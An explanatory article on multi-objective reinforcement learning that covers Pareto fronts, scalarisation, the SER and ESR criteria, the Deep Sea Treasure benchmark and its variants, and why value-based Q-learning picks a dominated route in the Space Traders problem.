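# Benchmarks and Real-World Adoption of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

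## What multi-objective reinforcement learning is, and what counts as adoption

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to do well on several measures of success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, or agent, observes the current situation (the state), picks an action and receives a reward, a number scoring what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over time. MORL keeps this loop but replaces the single reward with a vector, a list with one number per objective.

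One example is running a dam. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes reservoir control as perhaps the most heavily researched application of such methods. The state is the month and the amount of water behind the dam, and the action is how much water to release. Released water drives turbines and irrigates crops in the dry season, but releasing too much floods the valley, and a reservoir that is too full has no room for the next storm. *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a dam with these concerns. A multi-objective agent running it would receive separate monthly rewards for power, irrigation and flood safety.

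The formal name for such a problem is a multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks rewards the later they arrive, and a reward function that yields $d \geq 2$ numbers at every step. Only the last ingredient differs from the single-objective case. The value vector of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect, listed separately for each objective:

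$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector from the first step, $\mathbf{r}_2$ is the one from the second, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows $\pi$.

### Comparing policies

With a single reward, two policies can always be compared by value, but with a vector of rewards they sometimes can't, because one policy may be better for power and worse for irrigation. Suppose the dam's operator can choose among three policies with the following expected yearly totals (higher is better throughout).

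| Policy | Power | Irrigation | Flood safety | Equal-weight average | Smallest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, power first | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| B, irrigation first | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C, compromise | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 | 5 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every objective } i, \quad \text{with } V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for at least one objective } j.$$

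None of the three policies dominates another. A fourth policy worth (4, 5, 6) would be worse than C on power and no better on the other objectives, so the operator could discard it whatever anyone's preferences. The policies left after all such deletions form the Pareto front, which here is A, B and C.

Choosing a point on the front requires a utility function $u$, which turns a vector into a single number for how much a user likes it. The most common choice is a weighted sum, $u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V} = \sum_i w_i V_i$, with positive weights that add up to one. Combining several rewards into one, by a weighted sum or any other method, is called scalarisation.

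A weighted sum never selects C, the compromise in the table. The average of A and B is (6, 6, 6), which beats C on two objectives and ties on the third, so whatever the weights, at least one of A and B scores higher than C. Yet a user who judges a policy by its worst objective would choose C, because its lowest value is 5, compared with 2 for A and B. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a mine owner who prefers a site with some of both minerals, even though it holds less in total, to keep two sets of clients happy.

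A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighting $\mathbf{w}$, meaning some $\pi$ with $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \geq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$ for every other policy $\pi'$. In the example, the set is just A and B. If the compromise were worth (7, 7, 6), it would also belong to the set, because it would be the best policy whenever the weights on power and irrigation were roughly equal.

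Researchers disagree about how much of the Pareto front is worth learning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) argues against aiming for the whole front by default, because it is often too large to compute and much of it may be useless. It recommends starting from what is known about the user. For example, if the objectives are goods with market prices, utility is a weighted sum and the convex coverage set is enough. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this utility-based approach as the more common one, but notes that it requires someone to specify the form of the utility function beforehand.

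The operator could also get compromises from the smaller set by tossing a coin each January to choose A or B for the year. The expected result is (6, 6, 6), which is better than C. Hayes and colleagues explain that such mixtures can match anything on the Pareto front, if random choice is acceptable. It may not be for farmers below the dam, who would get either a 10 or a 2 every year.

### Average outcomes and single outcomes

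The coin toss exposes a choice that does not arise with a single additive reward. One can average the outcomes first and then ask how good the average is, or judge each outcome first and then average the judgements. With $\mathbf{G}$ for the return vector of one episode, the two criteria are:

$$\text{SER: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

The first is the scalarised expected return (SER), the second the expected scalarised return (ESR).

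Suppose a lottery gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, where the two numbers could measure power and irrigation, and utility is the smaller number. The average outcome is (5, 5), so the lottery is worth 5 under SER. Each actual outcome contains a zero, so the lottery is worth 0 under ESR. A policy that always delivered (1, 1) would be worth 1 under both criteria, making it worse than the lottery under SER but better under ESR.

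Whether SER or ESR is right depends on who bears the result, and over how long. A power company that runs the dam for decades can offset one year against another, so it has reason to use SER, but a farmer who goes bankrupt after one dry summer needs ESR. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a relaxed employer only needs to be on time on average, but if the employer fines each late arrival, every journey counts. ESR also suits a patient who will undergo a treatment once, because the average over many patients is irrelevant to them.

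Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third possibility, applying utility to the reward at every step and summing the results. They illustrate all three with a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks over thirty days. The ESR policy rotated the workers and held everyone's monthly dose near the threshold, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER policy protected the two experienced workers and sacrificed the third. The step-by-step policy mostly left people at the tasks that matched their skill. These differences are of the kind the formulas predict, but some of the variation may come from the learning algorithms, since each criterion had its own. Each criterion also had only three random seeds, and Mertens and colleagues offer the experiment only as a proof of concept.

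Non-linear utility also makes learning harder. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows. If utility is the smaller of two totals, this split fails because the worth of another unit of power in October depends on how much irrigation there has already been that year. The usual fix is to add the rewards received so far to the state, which makes the problem larger. ESR theory has also lagged. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for ESR. Mertens and colleagues point to a 2023 proposal, the distributional undominated set, which in principle contains every optimal policy under both criteria.

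With a weighted sum all of these difficulties vanish. Expectations and sums pass straight through it:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_2) + \gamma^2\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_3) + \cdots\big]$$

The same policy is then best under SER, ESR and the step-by-step criterion. An engineer who knows the weights can apply them to each reward as it arrives and use any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

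### Why not merge the rewards?

Some researchers hold that objectives should always be merged into a single reward. Roijers and colleagues trace this view to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. They do not deny that merging is often possible, but they list circumstances in which it is impossible, impractical or unwise. The weights may be unknown at training time, for instance because they depend on next month's electricity price. The people in charge may be unable to express their preferences as a formula, or the formula may be non-linear.

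Hayes and colleagues also criticise how merging works in practice. An engineer guesses some weights, trains, looks at the behaviour, and adjusts the weights until the result seems acceptable. This search covers only a few of the possible trade-offs, and doubling the weight on power does not double the power. Hand-tuning also leaves a decision that belongs to a government or a water board to whoever wrote the reward function. As evidence, they cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one merged reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found some better policies. We can't tell from this one comparison how often hand-tuning misses something that matters.

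### One policy, a set, or one policy with a dial

MORL methods differ in what training produces. Some learn one policy for preferences the designer already knows. With a weighted sum this is ordinary reinforcement learning, but a non-linear utility requires the special care described above.

Others learn a set of policies and leave the choice among them for later. The simplest way is to run a single-objective algorithm repeatedly with different weights. Hayes and colleagues tried this on a simulated dam with two objectives, avoiding floods and meeting water demand. Thirty runs with randomly drawn weights produced policies that mostly clustered around one trade-off. A single run of MONES, an evolutionary algorithm designed to spread its policies out, covered a much wider range. The comparison somewhat favors MONES, since random weights are a crude way to search and other methods choose the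 next weights more cleverly. The clustering is still instructive, because policies can bunch together even when the weights are evenly spread.

A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the objective weights as an input alongside the state and adjusts its behaviour to them. In a drought, the dam's operator could raise the weight on irrigation without retraining the network or storing a library of policies. Hayes and colleagues report that in a 2019 comparison by Abels and colleagues, a single network of this kind did best when preferences changed in real time. New designs continue to appear, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026).

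### How far an application got, and what became of its objectives

Claims that MORL "has been applied" to something can mean very different things. Most of them can be sorted by how far the system got toward real-world use, and by whether the running system keeps its objectives separate or its designers merged them into one reward before training.

Robotics has a useful precedent for grading how close research is to real-world use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades published work on six levels: simulation only, limited laboratory conditions, diverse laboratory conditions, confined real-world operation, diverse real-world operation, and commercial products. The paper acknowledges that the grading is partly subjective, because it relies on researchers' accounts of their own work and many papers describe a single real-world trial. The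 scale also suits robots better than software such as a video feed, which isn't tested in a physical laboratory.

Four coarser stages cover both. In a simulation, the policy controls only a model of the world. In a hardware trial, it drives a physical machine under test conditions. A live test, such as an A/B test, is a controlled comparison on real users or operations in which one group gets the new policy and another gets the old one. Production means routine use after testing has ended. The last two are easy to confuse, but a company can publish the results of a successful live test without saying whether it kept the policy.

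In practice, the second question is whether an operator can change the balance between objectives without retraining. If the dam's designers fixed the weights and trained on the weighted sum, the operator can't, though the controller may still serve irrigation well. Training a set of policies, or a single policy conditioned on preferences, would let the operator change the balance.

Some systems fall in between. Designers may estimate a separate value for each objective and then combine the estimates with fixed weights, which Roijers and colleagues note can make learning easier in large problems. They may instead maximise one objective subject to limits on the others. This differs from trading off objectives because a policy that breaks any limit ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it performs otherwise.

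A study can use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) without counting as adoption. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four Nile dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. The agent sets monthly water releases for twenty years and receives four rewards, based on Egypt's irrigation deficit, Sudan's irrigation deficit, the water level at the High Aswan Dam, and Ethiopia's hydropower. The objectives stay separate throughout, which seems right because the three governments have not agreed on any weights. But the whole study took place in simulation. It compared sets of policies by hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of trade-offs they cover. Even in simulation, the best of three MORL algorithms reached only 68% of the hypervolume of an established water-management method.

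That rival also returns a set of trade-offs, so the shortfall is not a reason to merge the objectives. It does suggest that MORL algorithms had not yet been shown to work well on problems of realistic size. Osika and colleagues built the Nile model because researchers were still testing mostly on toy tasks such as the grid game Deep Sea Treasure.

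## Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure is a grid game with two objectives, collecting treasure and saving time. Peter Vamplew and colleagues published it in 2011 as one of several benchmark problems for MORL, and researchers still test new algorithms on it first. The agent steers a submarine that starts at the surface, in the top-left corner. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and every move subtracts one point from the time objective. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, with the more valuable ones farther from the start. Reaching a treasure adds its value to the treasure objective and ends the episode.

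The agent's only meaningful decision is which treasure to go for. Kanazawa and Gupta (2023) note in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the exact Pareto front consists of the shortest route to each treasure. The last column below gives the treasure value, at the same number of steps, on a straight line between the nearest and farthest treasures.

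| Treasure | Fewest steps | Height of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

These step counts agree with the results for the original treasures in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025). With that paper's discount factor of 0.9, the ten routes give the individual returns it reports, to within rounding, and its hypervolume of 801.842 for the true front.

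### Why a weighted sum finds only two treasures

Every row of the table is Pareto-optimal among policies that don't randomise, because each larger treasure takes more steps to reach. Now put a weight $w$ on treasure and $1-w$ on time. Without discounting, a route of $s$ steps to a treasure worth $T$ scores

$$f_w(s,T) = wT - (1-w)s.$$

The nearest treasure scores $2w-1$ and the farthest scores $143w-19$. The two scores are equal at $w = 18/141 \approx 0.128$. Below that weight the submarine should take the nearest treasure, and above it the farthest. The other eight treasures are not optimal at any weight. They come closest at the tie, where the treasure worth 2 scores −2.36 and the treasure worth 50 scores −5.83, while the nearest and farthest treasures both score −0.74.

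The last column of the table shows why no other weight can help. Treasure 50 is 14 steps away. A mixture that goes to the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and to the nearest with probability 5/18 averages the same 14 steps but brings back 89.8, so it has a higher weighted score than treasure 50 for any positive $w$. The mixture's score is an average of the scores for the farthest and nearest treasures, so at least one of those two must also score higher than treasure 50, as with the compromise policy for the dam. The same argument applies to all eight treasures between the nearest and farthest, because they all lie below the straight line. If $w$ is zero, only time counts, so the nearest treasure scores highest.

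Tuning the weights by hand produces an abrupt jump in behaviour. As the weight rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the submarine moves one cell down at the first two settings and goes all the way across at the other nine. A finer grid would locate the jump more precisely but would not reveal a third behaviour.

Shah and Jeewa ran this experiment with learning agents. They trained one agent at each of eleven evenly spaced weights for 400,000 steps and averaged the results over ten trials. With weighted sums, the agents found only the nearest and farthest treasures. Discounting at 0.9 moves the tie between these two to a weight of about 0.30, but they still score highest. Shah and Jeewa also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can in principle find compromises that a weighted sum misses. With it, the agents found three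 treasures, and the third varied from run to run. One likely reason is the difficulty of using the Bellman equation with non-linear utility, which Kanazawa and Gupta raise for Chebyshev scalarisation.

Pareto Q-learning did much better, finding nine of the ten treasures. It keeps a set of value vectors for each state and action instead of merging them. Shah and Jeewa count treasure 24 as a miss, but this is doubtful because treasure 16 dominates it at a discount factor of 0.9. Treasure 24 then has a value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46, whereas treasure 16 has a higher value, 6.89, and a smaller penalty, 6.13. The discounted front therefore has nine points, and the algorithm seems to have found all of them.

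The mixture beats treasure 50 on average, which is also a reason not to want treasure 50. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the general result that once policies may randomise, the set of achievable expected returns is a convex polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. On the original map, with its fixed start, the eight middle treasures are then no longer on the front. The owner of a large fleet, who cares about averages (the SER case), therefore has no reason to seek them.

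A single crew with air for 14 steps is better off going for the treasure worth 50 than following the mixture. If its utility is the value of the treasure when it arrives in time and zero otherwise, going for that treasure gives a utility of 50. The mixture runs out of air on 72% of trips and brings back the smallest treasure, worth 1, on the rest, so its expected utility is about 0.28. The eight missing policies therefore matter to users who must live with one outcome, or who can't accept a policy that chooses at random.

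### How small the problem is

In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) worked out how little an algorithm has to learn. The grid has 110 cells, but the submarine can reach only 60 of them. With four moves per cell, a lookup table needs about 240 entries, which Cassimon and colleagues consider a strong argument for using harder problems to test deep neural networks. Moves are also deterministic, so the same action in the same cell always has the same effect.

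They prove two further results that shrink the search considerably. First, hitting the sea floor leaves the submarine where it was and wastes a step, so any route with a collision is dominated by the same route without it. Second, the original rules stop an episode after 1,000 steps, and a policy that reaches this limit without finding a treasure is dominated by one that finds a treasure.

Cassimon and colleagues place the original Deep Sea Treasure closer to ESR than to SER, but the distinction makes little difference on this map. The start is fixed and nothing is random, so a deterministic policy earns the same return in every episode, and the utility of the average return equals the average utility. Tests on this map would therefore not reveal that an algorithm confuses the two criteria.

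The replacement adds fuel as a third objective. The submarine has a velocity instead of stepping from cell to cell, and each action changes that velocity by up to three units in each direction. Fuel use is the sum of the squared changes, so one change of three units uses 9 units of fuel, while three changes of one unit use 3 in total. Getting somewhere quickly therefore uses more fuel. The agent also sees its position relative to each treasure, so it could learn to navigate if the treasures were moved around, whereas the original only requires it to memorise routes.

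With 60 positions, 121 possible velocities and 49 actions, the new problem has at most

$$60 \times 121 \times 49 = 355{,}740$$

state-action pairs, compared with 240. The true number is probably lower, since the submarine can't reach every velocity in every position.

Finding the exact front took an exhaustive search of 33 hours on 28 processors. The front has 25 useful points because most treasures now offer several trade-offs between time and fuel, though treasures 5 and 24 are no longer on it. A 26th point, staying still for 1,000 steps and using no fuel, is technically optimal, so time-outs are no longer always dominated. Crashing is also a loophole because it stops the submarine without using fuel.

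Nine of the 25 points lie inside the convex hull, where a weighted sum can't select them. In the original problem, eight of the ten points do, so weighted sums miss a smaller share of the points in the bigger problem. Cassimon and colleagues did not run any learning algorithms on the bigger problem, and they still call it a toy problem.

### Same name, different problem

The most consequential change to the game was to its treasure values. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) tested an algorithm that builds a convex coverage set by solving a series of weighted-sum problems. With the original values, that set has only two members, which makes the game a poor test of the algorithm, so they changed the values to make the best route to each treasure part of the set.

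In a later version, which Kanazawa and Gupta list next to the original, values run from 0.7 for the nearest treasure to 23.7 for the farthest. The gains shrink with distance, whereas in the original they grow. The second treasure is worth 7.5 more than the first, but the last is worth only 1.3 more than the one before it. If each step subtracts 1.2 from a treasure's value, the fourth treasure, worth 14.0 and seven steps away, nets 5.6. Its neighbours, worth 11.5 and 15.1, net 5.5 each, so a weighted sum picks the fourth. Kanazawa and Gupta call this version easier for that reason. The eighth treasure, worth 20.3, is a borderline case. Without discounting, it lies exactly on the line between its neighbours, so a weighted sum can rank it joint first but never first alone. A small amount of discounting breaks the tie in its favour.

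Researchers usually call this the convex version and the original the concave one, but a reader who relies on the label alone could easily mistake one for the other. For example, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe treasures whose values grow exponentially with distance, as in the original, but call the resulting front strictly convex. They allow randomised policies and start the submarine from a random cell, so the front they analyse is convex whatever the treasures are worth.

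Mossalam and colleagues also introduced a version in which the agent receives a small picture of the grid instead of the submarine's coordinates. This is harder for a neural network, which must first locate the submarine. But in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Abels, Roijers and colleagues called this version "relatively trivial" because there are still only four actions and about 50 distinct pictures. They proposed a mining game with continuous states as a replacement.

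*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) uses two new layouts of the map to study whether policies with similar returns also behave alike. In the "Smooth" layout, the treasures follow a descending curve, and going farther along it steadily raises both the reward and the penalty. In the "Left-Right" layout, quite different behaviours can earn comparable returns, so someone choosing from a list of value vectors would not know which behaviour they were getting. The original map can't be used to study this because each return on its Pareto front corresponds to a different destination.

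Even the basic rules vary. Under the rules Cassimon and colleagues give, hitting the sea floor uses up a step, but in Kanazawa and Gupta's version it ends the episode. Mossalam and colleagues rescaled both rewards to between 0 and 1.

All of this makes scores from different papers nearly impossible to compare. A higher hypervolume is better within one setup, but the following values come from different setups and can't be ranked against each other. For the original treasures, measured from zero treasure and 50 lost steps, a perfect set of policies scores 4,255 without discounting and 801.842 with a discount factor of 0.9. On the convex version with a discount factor of 0.99, the best methods in Kanazawa and Gupta's comparison score 241.73 and recover the whole front. *SURFACE* (2026), which runs weighted-sum training on the game, reports values close to 1.

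The ranking of methods can also change with the treasure values. PD-MORL, an algorithm that takes the objective weights as an input, is among the methods that recovered the whole convex front, a result Kanazawa and Gupta took from earlier published work. On the original treasures, weighted sums can prefer at most two of the ten across all weights, however well the agent learns. A claim that a method "solves Deep Sea Treasure" therefore cannot be interpreted without the treasure values.

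Researchers now use more than one version of *Deep Sea Treasure*, but the convex one has the advantage of being the default in MO-Gymnasium, a public library of MORL test problems. Its documentation gives the convex map of Yang and colleagues (2019) as the standard setting, with concave and mirrored maps as options. *SURFACE* uses the library's version, and so does *SURF* (2026), which adjusts the weights during a search so that the resulting policies spread evenly along the front. Such a method needs a front on which different weights lead to different treasures. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), on the control of communication networks, cites Yang and colleagues and a second paper that used the convex values. Shah and Jeewa chose the original version to show where weighted sums fail.

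Cassimon and colleagues recommend that researchers always report results on the default settings alongside any custom ones, and publish the complete configuration as a file that others can load.

### What a good result is worth

Researchers still use the game mainly because its exact front is known. *From Intents to Actions* calls the front a reliable benchmark for this reason. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025), from a neighbouring field that estimates the properties of systems from simulated runs, also notes that the correct front is easy to compute because the original game has no randomness. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the game among its tests as a classic.

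Because Deep Sea Treasure's true front is known, Shah and Jeewa could identify the good policies that their methods missed. Their second experiment used Four-Room, a larger grid world whose true front is unknown. The weighted sum beat the Chebyshev function there by a wide margin, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49, and the two found different sets of policies. But Shah and Jeewa could not tell how many good policies both had missed.

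Researchers also disagree somewhat about how easy the game is. Kanazawa and Gupta call its simplicity deceptive, because an agent that explores at random will find the nearby treasures long before the distant ones and may settle for them. Shah and Jeewa's tuning runs partly support this. Even with 100,000 or 200,000 steps of training on a grid of only 60 cells, their Chebyshev agents often stopped at the shallow treasures. But single-objective agents face this exploration problem too, and an algorithm could overcome it without being any better at handling trade-offs.

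Researchers studying trade-offs learn more from a method's failure on Deep Sea Treasure than from its success. A method that can't recover ten known routes through a fixed grid has a flaw that someone can find and inspect, whereas success shows only that the method can fill in a small table for a problem with two objectives and no randomness.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tried to learn good policies by imitating experts with different priorities, one who saves time and one who maximises treasure. Training a single policy on the pooled demonstrations never reached the Pareto front, however much data they added. Because they had computed the front exactly, they could compare the failed policy with the nearest optimal one. The failed policy chose at random wherever the experts disagreed, whereas the optimal one did so in only one cell, between two adjacent treasures. An earlier theorem held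 that neighbouring policies on the front differ in exactly one state. Two points on this front were exceptions because several policies there earned identical returns, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues proved a more general version.

Their own method pools the experts' data only in cells where the demonstrations show no disagreement. With five demonstrations from each expert, it borrowed some moves that led the time-saver away from the nearest treasure. With fifty, the time-saver's own demonstrations covered most of those cells, which revealed the disagreements and almost eliminated the errors. They then moved to a simulated drone with continuous positions and speeds, where two experts almost never pass through exactly the same state. The method therefore has to pool data from similar states, and more data no longer corrects the resulting errors.

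## Space Traders and other small test worlds

The original Deep Sea Treasure has no randomness, so it can't be used to test how a MORL algorithm copes when the same action can lead to different results. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) examines this with an even smaller problem called Space Traders. It has two states and three actions, few enough to check every policy by hand, but a widely used family of algorithms usually learns the wrong policy.

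In Space Traders, a trader on planet A has to deliver a shipment to planet B and come home with the payment. On each leg, the trader chooses between a slow, safe indirect route, a direct route where pirates may attack, and a teleporter that takes no time but fails more often. One objective gives a reward of 1 for getting home, and the other gives a penalty equal to the time taken. Losing the ship ends the episode.

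| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if successful | Time if lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – |
| A to B | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| A to B | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – |
| B to A | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 |
| B to A | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

Without randomising, the trader has nine policies, one for each pair of routes. Take the one that flies direct to B and returns indirectly. Nine trips in ten succeed and last 6 + 10 = 16 units, and the tenth ends after 1 unit, so the average time is

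$$0.9 \times 16 + 0.1 \times 1 = 14.5.$$

The same calculation gives the success rate and average time of all nine.

| Outward route | Indirect return | Direct return | Teleport return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 22 | 90%, 19.9 | 85%, 12 |
| Direct | 90%, 14.5 | 81%, 12.61 | 76.5%, 5.5 |
| Teleport | 85%, 8.5 | 76.5%, 6.715 | 72.25%, 0 |

The trader wants the shortest average time, provided that at least 88% of trips succeed. With $v_1$ for the average success rate and $v_2$ for the average time reward (minus the time taken), the utility function is

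$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \begin{cases} v_2 & \text{if } v_1 \geq 0.88 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold applies to the average over many trips, which makes this an SER problem. Only three policies meet it, and the fastest is direct out and indirect back (DI). The reverse, indirect out and direct back (ID), succeeds equally often but takes 5.4 units longer on average. A policy can include one risky direct leg and still meet the threshold, and on a successful trip, going direct saves six units on the way out but only two on the way back.

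A weighted sum never selects DI, for the same reason that it never selects the middle treasures in Deep Sea Treasure. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a trader who teleports out on 65% of trips, takes the indirect route out on the rest and always returns indirectly would succeed 90.25% of the time and take 13.225 units on average, beating DI on both objectives. Teleporting out on 80% of trips instead would meet the threshold exactly and take 11.2 units on average. But some users need consistent behaviour, so finding the best deterministic policy still matters.

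Switching to ESR doesn't help either. A single trip succeeds or fails, so the threshold would rule out any policy that ever loses a ship, leaving only the all-indirect policy at 22 units.

### Why Q-learning picks the wrong route

Q-learning estimates the return that will follow each action in each state (the action's Q-value) and picks the action with the best estimate. The multi-objective version stores a vector for each action, with one estimate per objective. It adds the rewards received so far to each vector and ranks the totals with the utility function.

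The mistake is easiest to see at B, where a ship has received no reward for success yet, whichever route it took to get there. From B, the indirect route always succeeds and takes 10 time units, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time and takes 7.9 on average, and the teleporter succeeds 85% of the time. The threshold rules out the teleporter, and the direct route is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses the direct route back.

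At A, the agent then compares the outward routes assuming a direct return (the middle column of the table above). Their success rates are 90%, 81% and 76.5%. Only the indirect outward route meets the threshold, so the agent learns ID, a policy that DI dominates.

A direct flight home from B succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the threshold only if every ship reaches B. A direct flight out loses 10% of the ships, so flying directly both ways lowers overall success to 81%. After a direct flight out, the agent should therefore return indirectly, but the Q-values at B are based only on trips that reached B. Adding past rewards to the state, the usual fix for non-linear utility, doesn't help here because the success reward on reaching B is zero for every outward route.

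Vamplew and colleagues credit the general explanation to work on probabilistic planning by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati in 2007. In their example, a plan leads to one branch 20% of the time and to another 80% of the time, and it must succeed at least 60% of the time overall at the lowest average cost. On the rare branch, one option costs 50 and always succeeds, while another costs 10 and succeeds half the time. On the common branch, the only option that ever succeeds costs 30 and works 75% of the time. The option costing 10 fails the 60% test on its own branch, but choosing it gives an overall success rate of $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.7$ and cuts the average cost from 35 to 27. Applying the test to each branch separately is therefore too strict, whereas a local rule at planet B allows too much risk.

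The failure requires a particular combination: random transitions, a non-linear utility applied to averages, and a user who wants a policy that doesn't randomise.

### Attempts to repair the algorithm

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, measured how often the failure occurs and tried three remedies. They ran each combination of method and map 20 times, with 20,000 training episodes per run, and counted the runs that ended on the best policy. They also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each new result moves an estimate, by either holding it at 0.01 or shrinking it steadily to zero.

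| Method | Map | Best policy | Successes, shrinking rate | Successes, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Original | DI | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Penalty for lost ships | Original layout | DI | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Penalty for lost ships | Extra state | DI | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Global statistics (MOSS) | Original | DI | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Global statistics (MOSS) | Swapped times | ID | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
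| Whole-policy choice | Original | DI | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Whole-policy choice | Swapped times | ID | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Whole-policy choice | Extra state | DI | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With a shrinking learning rate, standard Q-learning ended on ID in all 20 runs, as expected from the argument above. With the constant rate, 13 runs ended on ID, four on the all-indirect policy, two on a policy that misses the threshold, and one on DI. That single success looks like luck, since the same algorithm never found DI when the shrinking rate let its estimates settle.

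The first remedy keeps the algorithm unchanged and subtracts 1 from the success objective whenever the ship is lost. Success now ranges from −1 to 1, so the equivalent threshold is 0.76. The algorithm tracks expected past rewards rather than actual ones. After a direct flight to planet B, that expected total is −0.1, which reflects the chance of losing the ship on the way. A direct return adds 0.8 on average, and $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ is below the threshold, so the agent takes the indirect route home.

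This worked every time with a shrinking learning rate, but its success depended on the map's layout. Ding and colleagues added a state on the direct route out, which delayed the penalty. The expected total at B returned to zero, and the agent went back to choosing ID. A designer could perhaps find another reward that works for that map, but would first need to know where the danger is.

MOSS, the second remedy, records how often an episode visits each state and what happens in the episodes that don't. If $p$ is the probability of reaching a state, $\mathbf{P}$ the average reward collected by then, and $\bar{\mathbf{E}}$ the average return of episodes that miss the state, MOSS values an action $a$ there at

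$$\mathbf{U}(a) = p\,\big(\mathbf{P} + \mathbf{Q}(a)\big) + (1-p)\,\bar{\mathbf{E}}.$$

After a direct flight out, $p$ is 0.9. A direct return then scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for success and fails the threshold, while an indirect return scores 0.9 and passes. This seems to be the missing information, and MOSS found DI in all 20 runs.

Ding and colleagues then swapped the times of the two legs, which makes ID the best policy, but MOSS still chose DI every time. An agent must sometimes try inferior actions in order to learn, and some of these lose the ship before B, so MOSS counts losses that the policy it is evaluating would not suffer. With an indirect flight out, $p$ should be 1, but if exploration pushes the estimate below about 0.978, a direct return falls under 88% and MOSS rejects it. Its perfect score on the original map is therefore weak evidence that it works, because it picks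 DI whether or not DI is best. Standard Q-learning has the opposite bias, and by the reasoning above it should get the swapped map right without correctly accounting for lost ships.

The third remedy makes the agent choose one of the nine complete policies before leaving A and follow it until the episode ends, so the agent makes no separate decision at B. With a shrinking learning rate, this succeeded in 59 of 60 runs across three maps, which is good evidence that local decisions caused the original failure. But the number of complete policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. That is $3^2 = 9$ here, and $4^{60}$, or more than $10^{36}$, for the 60 reachable cells of Deep Sea Treasure.

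### Noisy estimates

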